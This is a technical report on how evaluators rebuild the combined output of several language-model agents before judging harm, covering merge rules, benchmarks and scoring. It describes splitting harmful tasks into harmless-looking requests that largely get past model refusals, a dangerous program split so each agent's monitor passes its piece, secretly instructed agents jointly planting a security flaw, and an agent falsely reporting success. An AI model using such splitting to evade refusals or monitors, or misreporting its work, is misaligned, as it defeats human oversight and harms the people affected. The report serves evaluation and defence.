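# Reconstructing final artifacts from the work of several language-model agents

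## Why work split among agents must be put back together before it is judged

When several language-model agents share one job, each writes part of a program, document, plan or dataset. An evaluator who wants to know whether the result is dangerous must first put the parts together, because the whole can have a harmful property that none of the parts has. A reviewer may find every part acceptable and still miss what the whole does. Most methods for reconstructing the final artifact come from software engineering, where teams of people have merged each other's work for decades, and much of the evidence about agents comes from coding tasks from 2026.

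### Agents and the way they share a task

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a file editor or a command line. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, describes agents as software that uses a large language model to plan and carry out its own actions toward goals people set. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a shorter definition from Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic: "models using tools in a loop". The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, runs the commands the model writes and returns the output to the model as its next input.

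Coding products now let one agent hand out work to others. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. A main agent starts a subagent with a message describing its job. The subagent keeps its own conversation, works on the same files as the main agent, and reports back when it finishes. Large programs are hard to divide this way because their modules share data and depend on one another, so somebody has to integrate the parallel work.

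A few terms from software recur throughout. A repository is a folder of project files and the history of every change to them. A patch lists the lines that a change adds and removes, so that a person or program can apply it to another copy. A container is an isolated environment that holds a program and the libraries and settings it needs. An evaluator can start, inspect and delete it. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A model used as a judge is a language model that reads and evaluates an output. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends such a judge for complex tasks, where an agent may reach a correct result in a way that fixed tests don't cover.

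*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a system that divides coding work among agents and merges the results. A manager agent studies the repository and works out which files depend on which. It assigns a piece of work to an "engineer" agent only after merging everything that piece depends on, and it gives files with circular dependencies to a single engineer. Each engineer edits an isolated copy of the repository, runs the tests that involve its files, and submits its changes. The manager then tries to merge them into the main copy. If they conflict with another engineer's edits, the engineer who submitted them has to resolve the conflict.

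Agents that work side by side now usually work in isolated copies. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains that agents sharing one folder overwrite each other's files and cause test failures unrelated to the feature they are working on. With isolated copies, the combined program does not exist until someone merges them, and the team may drop some of the candidates at that point. The checks along the way are also about whether the code works. Geng and Neubig's engineers test their own code before they submit it, and the manager does not review the code in detail at every merge. A program can pass these checks without anyone asking what harm the merged version could do.

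In this report, a contribution is any output of one agent that may become part of a combined result. The final artifact is the combined code, document, plan or dataset that the evaluator judges.

### The nightly report

Suppose a company has a program that reads the customer database every night and writes a report of sales totals to a file on the company's server. The company asks three agents for one change each. Agent A expands the report from totals to full customer records so that support staff can look up individual orders. Agent B adds a step that uploads the report to cloud storage so that a second office can fetch it. Agent C makes that storage publicly readable so that the company's website can load product pictures from it. Each request has an ordinary use and each agent carries out its own correctly, but together the changes cause the program to publish every customer's name,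 address and purchases the next night.

Take the hazard to be that anyone on the internet can read customer records. Of the seven possible combinations of changes, one produces it:

| Changes present | What the nightly run does | Are customer records public? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Writes full records to the company's server | No |
| B | Uploads totals to private storage | No |
| C | Writes totals to the company's server; the public storage holds no report | No |
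| A and B | Uploads full records to private storage | No |
| A and C | Writes full records to the company's server; the public storage holds no report | No |
| B and C | Uploads totals to public storage | No |
| A, B and C | Uploads full records to public storage | Yes |

An evaluator who tests each change alone, and then every pair, finds nothing wrong. Ordinary tests of the three features would also pass, because the program does exactly what each request asked for.

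Agent C's change may not even appear in the code. If C made it by sending a single command to the storage provider, the repository holds only the work of A and B, and the public setting exists in the environment state, meaning the files, databases and services at a given moment. Anthropic's guidance on testing agents defines the outcome of a test as the final state of the environment. In its example, a single agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the nightly report, the outcome is whether a stranger can download the file.

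Security researchers have built test cases with the same structure. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) contains chains of three routine work requests that together open a security hole, although a single agent handles the requests one after another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, calls an effect "composition-induced" if it appears only when agents or steps are combined. An inherited effect stays largely the same when the connection between the agents is removed, and an amplified effect is one that interaction merely makes more likely or worse. If agent A had posted the records on a public page by itself, the leak would have been inherited, and reading A's contribution would have been enough to find it. To tell which kind of effect is behind a harm, the evaluator has to remove a connection or a part and check again,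 as the rows of the table do.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Spera (2026) proves a formal version of this claim in *Safety is Non-Compositional*.

Spera's model has a finite set of capabilities, such as searching for flights or issuing a booking, and rules that connect them. A rule S → T adds the capabilities in T once every capability in S is present. The closure of a starting set X, written cl(X), is the set of capabilities present after the rules have been applied until they add nothing new. The evaluator names a set F of forbidden capabilities, and X is safe if cl(X) contains none of them. The theorem is that two safe sets X and Y can have an unsafe union X ∪ Y.

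The proof needs three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden, and the single rule {u₁, u₂} → {f}. An agent that holds only u₁ cannot fire the rule, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, and the agent is safe. So is an agent that holds only u₂. When the two agents combine their capabilities, the rule fires and cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Two agents that are each safe can be unsafe together because the rule joins its preconditions with "and". If every rule had a single precondition, anything the pair could reach would trace back, one step at a time, to one starting capability, and the agent that held it could have got there alone. That argument fails when a rule requires several capabilities at once. The nightly report fits the model with one more precondition: {full records, upload, public storage} → {published records}. Spera calls an unsafe set of capabilities minimally unsafe if removing any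 one member makes it safe, and shows that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain such a set. The three changes in the nightly report form a minimally unsafe set.

The result depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real projects. The model assumes that capabilities, once present, stay. In the nightly report, another agent might close the storage again before the upload runs, and then the three changes would never operate together. The model also assumes that the agents pool everything they have. If B uploads to one storage folder while C opens a different one, nothing leaks. Finally, the result requires a fixed list of the rules and an F that someone wrote down in advance.

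That last assumption matters most to an evaluator. Checking a pooled set is fast with the list, because the time to compute a closure grows only linearly with the size of the list. But nobody has the list for a real program, and no document at the company states that combining full records, an upload and public storage results in publication. An evaluator can work without the list by building the final artifact and running it, since the running program combines the parts by its actual rules, including those that nobody wrote down.

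The theorem shows that such combinations can exist, so a verdict of "safe" on each part does not by itself carry over to the whole. It does not estimate how often they occur in real systems or make every combination suspect. Spera concedes that the phenomenon was already familiar in logic and that security specialists have studied combined privileges for decades, and claims novelty for the formal treatment for AI agents. Spera also examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a conjunctive dependency, where a step needs two or more earlier results at once, as a travel itinerary needs both the flight and the hotel. This suggests that the main ingredient of the theorem is common, but the figure does not count safety incidents and depends largely on an automatic labelling rule.

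*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* gives a more concrete sign. In this Anthropic experiment, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run. To locate bugs, Carlini built most of the Linux kernel with an established compiler and the remaining files with the agents' compiler. Some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked on its own. These bugs were ordinary and harmless, but they have the same structure as the theorem, and testing each file separately would have missed them.

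Spera goes further and writes that an architecture which checks components separately has no formal guarantee of safety for the whole, which is too strong a claim. The company could forbid every agent to change storage permissions. Anyone could check that rule agent by agent, and it would have prevented the leak, though it would also have blocked the product pictures.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that a list of approved agents cannot always identify exactly which pairs are safe. In their construction, one agent sends a number, and another runs a dangerous program only if it receives the number it is waiting for. Each agent is safe alone, and a pair is unsafe only when the numbers match. Suppose a list of approved agents existed such that a pair was safe exactly when both members were on it. Mismatched pairs are safe, so every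 one of these agents would have to be on the list. But then the list would also approve the matching pairs, which are unsafe. A list can therefore exclude every unsafe pair only by also refusing some harmless ones.

The same paper describes a dangerous program that runs "in pieces". One agent runs a first program and sends the output to a second agent, which runs another program on it. Neither program is equivalent to the dangerous one, but run in sequence they compute the same thing as it does. A monitor attached to each agent lets its piece through, even if that monitor could recognise the dangerous program perfectly. The example in the proof is rather artificial, because the first piece only disguises the input, and the second removes the disguise and does nearly all the computation. The point about monitors still holds, because each monitor sees only one agent's piece. Franco and Gershenson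 observe that a monitor with a view of every agent faces only the problem of judging one larger agent. Reconstruction helps by reducing the problem to that one, but they also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether even a single agent will run a dangerous program.

### What makes the rebuilding difficult

Three tidy changes to one program are an easy case. The parts may instead lie in different places. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of 120 coding tasks, requires coordinated changes in about two repositories per task on average, and a setting like agent C's may not be in a repository at all. The parts also change over time. When Carlini's agents all got stuck on the same bug, each fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so the file an agent wrote was often no longer the file in use. The parts can also conflict. Carlini reports frequent merge conflicts, even though the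 agents claimed tasks in advance to avoid duplicate work. Finally, sometimes no agent joins the parts. Yang and colleagues point to privacy cases in which several views of a dataset are each permissible but together reveal protected information. A later reader, program or process combines them, so the evaluator has no merged file to start from. The evaluator faces all four problems before any test for harm, because the first step is to settle on an assembly rule, the stated procedure that turns a set of contributions into one final artifact.

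## What counts as the final artifact

Evaluators have to decide what counts as the result of the agents' work before they can state an assembly rule. For the nightly report, the result could be the program in the repository, the state of the server and cloud storage the next morning, or everything the three agents wrote while working. One of these can expose customer records when another does not, so the choice can change the verdict.

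### Four candidates

The declared deliverable is whatever the agents or their task instructions specify as the result. It may be a patch, the main version of a repository, a file with an agreed name or a final message to the user. *GraphForge* (2026), which creates workplace tasks for training agents, starts from the declared deliverable. Automatic checks confirm that the promised files exist, open in the right format and, for spreadsheets, contain the required sheets and formulas. A model judges the content only after these checks.

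The final environment state is the state of the environment at a stated moment after the agents stop. It is easy to confuse with the declared deliverable. *DynSTEER* (2026), a method for evaluating agents stage by stage, groups benchmarks that inspect only final code patches with those that inspect only database records. But an agent hands over a patch, while a database record is part of the environment and may have changed without any agent mentioning it.

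*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains how τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, scores runs by their final environment state. A task counts as solved if the run ends in a state equivalent to the target state produced by a reference sequence of tool calls, even if the agent took a different route. Comparison with a target suits a function check, which tests that the assembled artifact builds and does its ordinary job. It is less suited to a hazard check, in which a test or judge decides whether the artifact has the harmful property in question, because a harm such as customer records becoming public can occur in countless different states. For a hazard check, the evaluator has to test for the property itself.

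When an evaluator inspects the environment also matters. If agent C finishes at five in the afternoon, an evaluator who checks then finds no leak, because the program runs only at night and has not yet made any customer records public.

Everything the agents emitted means all their outputs, including messages, commands, drafts and abandoned versions. The evaluator collects these from the trace, the time-ordered record of what the agents said, read, wrote and executed. The collection includes text that the agents later deleted, which is no longer in the environment state. It excludes the company's customer database, which existed before the agents started, and it does not specify how to combine the parts.

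One candidate for the final artifact is the set of artifacts a later user could build, which the evaluator counts as harmful if any member is harmful. The evaluator has to state what the user starts with and which operations the user may perform. Without these limits, every project would count as harmful, because a skilled programmer could turn the company's original program into a leak without any help from the agents. The evaluator should also exclude anything the same user could have built just as easily without the agents' work.

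An evaluator can collect separate evidence for several of these candidates in one run. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates test environments for agents, grades an agent by checking the log of its actions, what it said and the files it created. For agent C, the evidence would be the command that opened the storage, C's message reporting it, and any configuration file that records the setting, each of which can exist without the others.

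### Dead code, stray branches, old drafts and rivals

The candidates give the same result when every agent finishes its part, someone merges everything and nothing is left over. They give different results in messier projects. Suppose agent C writes the public setting into a configuration file, so all three changes belong to the repository. Suppose also that the environment state is the one on the morning after the first nightly run, and that the later user can make one edit or one merge.

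Dead code is code that is in a program but never runs. If agent B writes the upload function but never adds a call to it, the declared program contains the function but publishes nothing when run. A judge that reads the code may report a leak that a test of the running program would not find, so evaluators who have chosen the artifact still have to decide how to check it. Adding one line would complete the leak, and somebody may well add it because the second office is still waiting for its report.

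A branch is a separate line of changes in a repository, and it affects the main program only after someone merges it. If B's upload stays on a branch, the environment state stores it, but it is not part of the main program and nothing runs it. Ignoring such branches is reasonable if the company deletes them after each project, but risky if it routinely merges old ones.

A discarded draft can do harm without any further edit. Suppose agent A writes the version with full records, runs it once as a test, and then rewrites the program to export only order numbers. The test output stays in the report folder. If B's upload copies the whole folder, the test output goes to public storage with the new report. An evaluator who rebuilds the program from the repository and runs it in an empty folder would see no leak, because the test output exists only on the company's server. If A had deleted the test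 output before the upload, only the trace would show that it had existed.

The declared deliverable is undefined when two agents submit competing versions of it. Suppose two agents both take on A's job, one exporting full records and the other exporting order numbers, and both submit their version as finished. The evaluator could follow the manager agent's choice, take the latest version that passes the function check, or judge both and report two verdicts. If only one version is on the nightly schedule, the environment state shows which one is final. Merging the two would be a mistake, since the result might be a program that neither agent proposed.

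| Case | Declared deliverable | Environment state | Everything emitted | What a user could build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload is dead code | Contains the upload, but no leak when run | No leak | All three parts present | Leak after one added line |
| Upload on an unmerged branch | Upload missing, no leak | Branch stored but not running, no leak | All three parts present | Leak after one merge |
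| Old draft in the report folder | No leak when run in an empty folder | Leak | All three parts present | Leak without any edit |
| Two rival versions of A's change | Undefined until someone chooses | Leak if the full-records version is on the schedule | All three parts present, one in two versions | Leak if the user chooses full records |

The column for everything emitted barely changes, because parts that have appeared in the trace stay there whether or not anything connects them. The emitted parts are useful for finding pieces that might combine, but an evaluator who treats them all as the final artifact will flag many projects in which nothing harmful could run.

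### Why the rule has to be stated

The case for stating an assembly rule rests on three premises. First, a whole can be harmful when none of its parts is, which the nightly report illustrates and Spera's theorem proves for a simple model. Second, the contributions alone don't determine the whole. Someone has to decide which versions count, in what order to apply the edits, and in what environment the result runs. Third, different decisions can produce different wholes, some harmful and some not. The old draft in the report folder is an example, because the same contributions leak on the company's server but not in an empty folder.

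It follows that a harm rate depends on the rule behind it. Write xⱼ for the contributions and starting environment in run j, R for the assembly rule, and h for the hazard check, which returns 1 if it finds the harm and 0 if not. Over N runs the harm rate is

H(R) = (1/N) × [h(R(x₁)) + h(R(x₂)) + … + h(R(x_N))].

Suppose the company repeats the nightly-report project ten times. In two runs, all three changes go live. In one run the upload is dead code, in three it stays on an unmerged branch, and in one an old draft sits in the report folder. In the other three, an agent never writes its part. The declared deliverable leaks in two runs. The environment state leaks in three, because it includes the old draft. A user who may make one edit or merge can produce the leak in seven. A report on these runs could correctly give the leak rate as 20%, 30% or 70%, depending on which of these it counts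 as the final artifact.

An evaluator can state the assembly rule in a sentence even if the team's own process leaves no choice to make. Most teams already have a process that merges the work, as Geng and Neubig's manager agent does, and that process is the rule. Different rules can lead to different verdicts, but they don't always. If every reasonable rule leads to the same verdict on every run, leaving the rule out does no harm, and an evaluator can show this by reporting the rate under two of them.

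The argument also doesn't establish a single correct rule. A company deciding whether to start the new program needs to know about the environment it will run in, while one about to publish its whole repository should worry about what strangers could build from the branches.

The hazard check also affects the harm rate, even for the same runs. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested single agents and kept an execution trace, the logs of the services the agent used and a snapshot of the environment after each run. Their main grading method combined fixed rules with a model's judgment. They compared it with a model judging alone, which they gave the full conversation, including every tool call, and the grader's source code. Across more than 2,000 traces, that model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined method found. When they added the service logs, it missed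 the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The combined method therefore did better because it ran the rules, not because it had more records. Twenty-seven violations are a small sample, but the result suggests that anyone publishing a harm rate should state both the assembly rule and the kind of check.

### The case for the declared deliverable

One objection is that the deliverable already has an obvious boundary. The company asked for a program, received one and will use it. Scratch files and abandoned branches are ordinary by-products, and counting them would penalise agents that tried several approaches before settling on a safe one. The declared deliverable is also easy to find, and two evaluators are likely to agree on what it is.

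Counting only the deliverable as the final artifact works whenever the user takes the deliverable and leaves the agents' environment behind. For example, a software maintainer who receives a patch takes only the patch, so the agent's leftover files can't affect the project.

When agents change live systems, a rebuilt program may not show everything they did. If agent C opened the storage with a single command, an evaluator who rebuilds the program next to a fresh, private storage folder will find the program harmless. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, records file changes, network activity and other effects on the system together with the agent's tool calls, because final messages can obscure what an agent did in its environment.

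Declarations can also be false. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, describe a task in which an agent had to get information from three employees in turn, with each answer needed for the next step. The agent misread one reply and passed on the wrong value, so the final environment contained none of the changes the task required, yet the agent reported success throughout. Here the declaration overstated the harm. An agent could also understate it by leaving something out, and letting agents decide what counts as the final artifact gives them control over what the evaluator sees.

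When several agents share the work, there may be nobody to declare the combined result. Agent A declares a fuller report, B declares an upload, and C declares a storage folder for product pictures. All three declarations are true, but no agent mentions publishing customer records. The task can name the deliverable in advance, which gives the agents less control over what counts as the artifact, but C's command would still fall outside the named deliverable. A sensible default is to use the declared deliverable for the function check and the environment state for the hazard check.

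### When the environment does the assembling

The task with the three employees comes from DecompBench, a benchmark that Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav built to study harmful jobs divided into smaller requests. It has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The tasks use an average of 2.6 real software services each, such as databases, code repositories and file storage. Each task exists both as a single request and as a series of three to nine smaller ones.

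For a divided task, the testers give the agent the requests one at a time and clear the conversation history between them. The agent can learn about earlier sessions only from what they left in the environment, such as a file or a changed database row. The testers reset the environment only before a new task. The assembly rule is to start from a clean environment, run the sessions in order and judge what is there at the end. Each session adds its work to the same files and services, so nobody merges anything afterwards. The assembler, meaning the person, program or model that carries out the assembly rule, only starts the sessions and keeps the environment intact between them.

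Each DecompBench task has about four yes-or-no checks on average for the changes that a successful attack would leave behind. A task counts as a full success only if every check passes. Fixed rules alone decide 74.9% of the checks, for example by looking for a particular row in a database. For another 13.3%, a program extracts an artifact such as a forged document and a model judges its content. In the remaining 11.8%, a model judges the trace alone. DecompBench therefore judges mostly the environment state, and a small share of its verdicts rest on what the agent emitted.

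| Model | Full success, whole task | Full success, divided task | Share of checks passed, divided task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 68.3% | 87.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 68.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 64.4% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.8% | 53.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | 48.2% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 42.7% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% | 64.5% |

The gap between whole and divided tasks mainly reflects when models refuse. Six of the seven models refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks, but declined any part of only 6% to 17% of the divided ones. The results on divided tasks matter more for reconstruction. Sessions that shared no conversation still brought the environment into the full harmful state in about a third to two thirds of the tasks. Most of the failures came from mistakes in carrying out the work. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus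 5 had lower success than smaller models from the same companies, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

The last column shows how much the definition of success matters. Qwen3-Coder-30B passed nearly two thirds of the checks but completed only a third of the tasks. A half-finished attack can still do damage. For example, if an agent has copied a database but not yet covered its tracks, the run counts as a failure under the full-success rate.

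Separate checks can also produce false positives. For the nightly report, an evaluator might check that the report contains full records, that a copy is in cloud storage and that the storage has a public folder. All three conditions are necessary for a leak, but if B uploads the report to one folder and C makes a different one public, all three hold and nothing leaks. The evaluator can test for the leak directly by trying to download the report as a stranger.

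DecompBench only partly models several agents at work, because it uses one model in successive sessions instead of a group. The sessions never overlap, so they cannot produce conflicting edits, and their order follows a single plan aimed at the harmful goal. The nightly report has no such plan, and its three ordinary requests happen to fit together. The success rates show what can be assembled in an environment when someone has arranged the parts, but they don't estimate how often such a combination arises by accident.

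### Scoring the agents instead of the whole

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, describe a framework for testing the security of multi-agent systems that scores the agents one at a time. After a run, a model reads the completed logs and gives each agent a score. An agent gets 0 if it refused the attack, 0.5 if it planned steps that would advance the attack but did not carry them out, and 1 if it carried out harmful actions. With scores s₁ to sₙ for n agents, ORBIT computes

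spread = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

attack success = 1 if the highest score is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The attack success rate is the average of the second value over all runs. The formula has no term for the combined result, so it doesn't suit the nightly report well. None of the three agents refuses or plans an attack, so no point on the scale describes them exactly. If the judge considers each contribution alone, every score should fall below 1, because each change is an ordinary response to an ordinary request. The highest score is then below 1, so the attack counts as failed whatever the three changes do together.

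A judge that reads the whole log and knows what to look for might recognise that the changes combine, and so give all three agents a 1. But if B never writes the upload, the same judge may still give A and C a 1 for doing their share, and the formula then counts the attack as successful even though no report reaches the storage.

| Changes made | What the judge considers | Scores for A, B, C | Spread | Attack counted as successful? | Are records public? |
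|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Each contribution alone | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| A, B and C | The whole log | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | The whole log | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | Yes | No |

These scores are hypothetical, but one of ORBIT's coding scenarios raises the same problem. Several agents fix different bugs in one shared copy of a repository, and two of them have secret instructions to add a security flaw together. In one version, the first agent writes a function that opens files without checking the file path, and the second calls it without checking the path either. The flaw exists only when both changes are present. Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 30% of 50 runs (95% confidence interval 19% to 44%).

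It is safest to read the 30% as the share of runs in which the judge found at least one agent carrying out its part. The share of repositories with a working flaw is unknown, because Hagag and colleagues describe no test of the final repository for the flaw itself. They separately report that the agents fixed 63% of the assigned bugs in these runs, which amounts to a check of function. The success criteria for ORBIT's built-in attacks are based on the presence of a piece of text, a pattern or a particular tool call, or on the absence of some condition. Under the published formula, a run could count as a success after only one of the two agents had done its half. The judge agreed with a human grader on 91% of a sample of 100, which supports its scores but does not show how often the flaw worked.

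ORBIT's own tables show that the choice of rule can more than double an attack success rate. For some experiments, Hagag and colleagues divide the runs in which agents acted harmfully into those that completed the harmful objective and those that did not. The formula does not make this distinction, since it counts an attack as a success if any agent scores 1. In a web-browsing test with Qwen3-235B and no defence, the agents completed the objective in 36% of runs and took harmful actions without completing it in another 41%. The paper reports 36% as the attack success rate, but the formula, applied literally, would give 77%.

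The choice of what to count can change which system looks more dangerous. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on the older model GPT-4o to write 160 pieces of malicious software. They compared a planner that hands its whole plan to one agent with a planner that directs four specialists. The planner with one agent completed the harmful objective more often, in 23.1% of tasks against 17.5%. If we also count tasks in which agents took harmful actions without completing the objective, the planner with four specialists has the higher rate, 42.5% against about 39%. Both differences are small enough that chance may explain them.

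## Merging code that agents wrote in parallel

When agents work in isolated copies of a program, the evaluator ends up with several versions of it. Git, the version-control tool that most software projects use, can often combine them automatically. When it can't, somebody has to decide which lines the combined program contains, and that decision can determine whether the program is harmful.

### How a three-way merge works

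A three-way merge compares two edited versions with their common base, the last version that both started from. If a line is in agent A's version but not in agent B's, the merge tool needs the base to tell whether A added the line or B removed it.

For each stretch of lines, call the base version o and the edited versions a and b. The tool follows four rules:

- If a = b, keep a.
- If a = o, only B changed the lines, so keep b.
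- If b = o, only A changed the lines, so keep a.
- If all three differ, report a conflict.

Suppose the nightly report is a four-line program. Agent A replaces the sales totals with customer records, and agent B adds the upload.

| Base | Agent A's version | Agent B's version | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rows = sales_totals(db)` | `rows = customer_records(db)` | same as base | `rows = customer_records(db)` |
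| `path = "/reports/nightly.csv"` | same as base | same as base | `path = "/reports/nightly.csv"` |
| `write_csv(path, rows)` | same as base | same as base | `write_csv(path, rows)` |
| no line | no line | `upload(path)` | `upload(path)` |
| `log("report done")` | same as base | same as base | `log("report done")` |

This is a clean merge, meaning Git completes it without reporting a conflict. Git only compares text, so it doesn't detect that the merged program uploads all customers' full records and will publish them once agent C opens the storage.

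Now suppose that each agent also renames the report file. A calls it `customers.csv`, because it no longer holds totals, and B calls it `office2.csv`, after the office that will fetch it. Both have changed the second line in different ways, so Git reports a conflict. A's two changed lines are next to each other, and Git treats them as one block. The conflict therefore covers both lines, and Git offers a choice between A's version of the block:

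```
rows = customer_records(db)
path = "/reports/customers.csv"
```

and B's version, which still has the old first line because B never touched it:

```
rows = sales_totals(db)
path = "/reports/office2.csv"
```

The order of merging rarely matters when all the edits are in separate places, but it does when the assembly rule uses the order to settle conflicts. A rule that skips any contribution that conflicts with those already merged keeps the work of whichever agent comes first. A union merge instead keeps both versions of the block, one after the other. The upload then contains all the customer records if B's lines come first, but none if A's do, because B's old line runs last and sets `rows` back to the sales totals. An assembly rule that can encounter conflicts should therefore fix the order in advance. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a coordination system for coding agents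 that applies an agent's patch before the patches of any agents that depend on it.

### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. The clash over the file name is a textual conflict, in which the edits overlap or one agent deletes something the other has changed.

In a build conflict, the merge is clean, but the merged code fails to compile or fails an automatic check. For example, agent A might add a required argument to `write_csv` while agent B adds a call to it elsewhere with the old arguments. Each version works alone, but the merged one doesn't compile.

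A semantic conflict is a fault that appears when edits are combined, even though they merge cleanly and the result builds. If one agent changes the report from dollars to cents and another adds an alert for totals above 10,000 dollars, the alert will go off at 100 dollars. The leak of customer records is also a semantic conflict. Agent A assumed that the file would stay on the company's server, and agent C assumed that the storage held only product pictures. A good test of the alert would catch the cents error, but every test of the three features would pass despite the leak. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) describes a benchmark for patches that work separately but fail together after a clean merge.

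Merged code can't be compiled until its textual conflicts are resolved, and it can't run until it compiles. The rate of textual conflicts is therefore a lower bound on how often edits interfere with each other.

### How often agents' pull requests conflict

A pull request is a request to merge a branch into a project's main version. Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in 2,807 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. For 79.4% of them, at least one other pull request opened by an agent was open in the same repository at the same time. To see whether such pull requests conflict, the researchers picked one pair from each of 747 repositories and reran the merge for the 716 pairs they could still retrieve.

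Other studies count different things, so their rates are not directly comparable:

| Source of the figure | What the test merges | Sample | Textual conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two open pull requests from the same product | 601 pairs | 19.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two open pull requests from different products | 115 pairs | 41.7% |
| MergeGym, by the same three researchers | Two accepted pull requests that changed a source file in common | 5,936 pairs | 21.1% |
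| AgenticFlict, as Xu and colleagues report it | One pull request and the branch it should join | Not given | 27.67% |

In the first two rows, "product" means a coding agent such as Codex or Devin. Pairs from different products conflicted twice as often as pairs from the same product, but later work by the same researchers weakens the evidence that agents from different products work badly together. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) looked at the 60 repositories with a usable pair of each kind. In these, 26 mixed pairs and 17 same-product pairs conflicted, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Mixed pairs are also rare, at 0.5% of all pairs open at the same time.

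None of these rates describes a team working on a shared task, because two pull requests in one repository may be unrelated. In the later study's larger collection, only 7.4% of the pairs changed any file in common.

Some conflicts involve whole files rather than two versions of a line. In 26.8% of the conflicts that Xu and colleagues classified, one side had changed a file that the other had deleted. In another 15.1%, both sides had created a file with the same name but different contents.

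Many of the conflicts involve changes that an agent's branch already contained when the agent started work. In 79 of 167 conflicts (47.3%), the two agents had edited no files in common. Suppose B starts a branch on Monday, a colleague rewrites the settings file on Tuesday, and A starts a branch on Wednesday. A's branch includes the colleague's rewrite. If B has edited the settings file, merging the two branches produces a conflict in a file that A never touched, because Git compares both branches with Monday's version. For the 79 pairs, Subramanian and colleagues tried to move both agents' own edits onto the version their branches had in common. They succeeded for 48 pairs, all of which then merged cleanly.

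An evaluator can avoid such conflicts by starting every agent from the same version. If the branches already exist, the evaluator can move the agents' edits onto one base, which separates their work from everyone else's. But the result may then lack changes in the company's real program, such as the colleague's new settings, and a hazard could depend on those changes.

### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which two agents have to produce code that works after a merge. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task consists of two features for the same version of a library. The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution that passes all the tests. But the features tend to involve the same code, and when programmers wrote a separate reference solution for each one,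 the solutions conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks.

Each of the two agents implements one feature in a separate container. The agents can send each other messages but can't see each other's files, and each may take up to 100 actions. When both have finished, the evaluator merges their patches with a standard Git command and tries some repairs if that fails. The evaluator then runs both features' tests on the merged code, and the pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent implements both features, so no merge is needed.

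| Model | Tasks passed by one agent | Tasks passed by a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

A smaller experiment on 46 tasks suggests that adding agents lowers the success rate, which fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

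Messages helped the agents avoid textual conflicts but didn't raise their success rate. The agents mostly discussed who would edit which lines. In one task, two agents agreed that the program would rotate a photo to its correct orientation before cropping it. Both predicted no conflict, and the merge was clean, but the merged function contained no rotation step. A test failed because the picture's width and height were swapped.

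These models date from 2025, and newer ones do better. In May 2026 the benchmark's team (CooperBench, 2026) published results for GPT-5.5 on nearly all the tasks. The team also tried pairs that shared a Git repository, and pairs in which a lead agent combined the work of both. *docs* (ProKil, 2026), a change submitted to the benchmark's code, reports a comparison on 50 tasks that includes pairs limited to messages. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which agents turn repeated failures into rules that the software then enforces, such as a required review before merging. On 47 tasks where every setup used the same model, Relic passed 28, a single agent passed 26, and the benchmark's standard pair did worse than the single agent.

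| Model and tasks | One agent | Pair, messages only | Pair, shared repository | Pair with extra structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 636 to 652 tasks | 56% | Not tested | 51% | 61% (lead agent) |
| GPT-5.5, 50 tasks | 48% | 26% | 56% | 62% (lead agent) |

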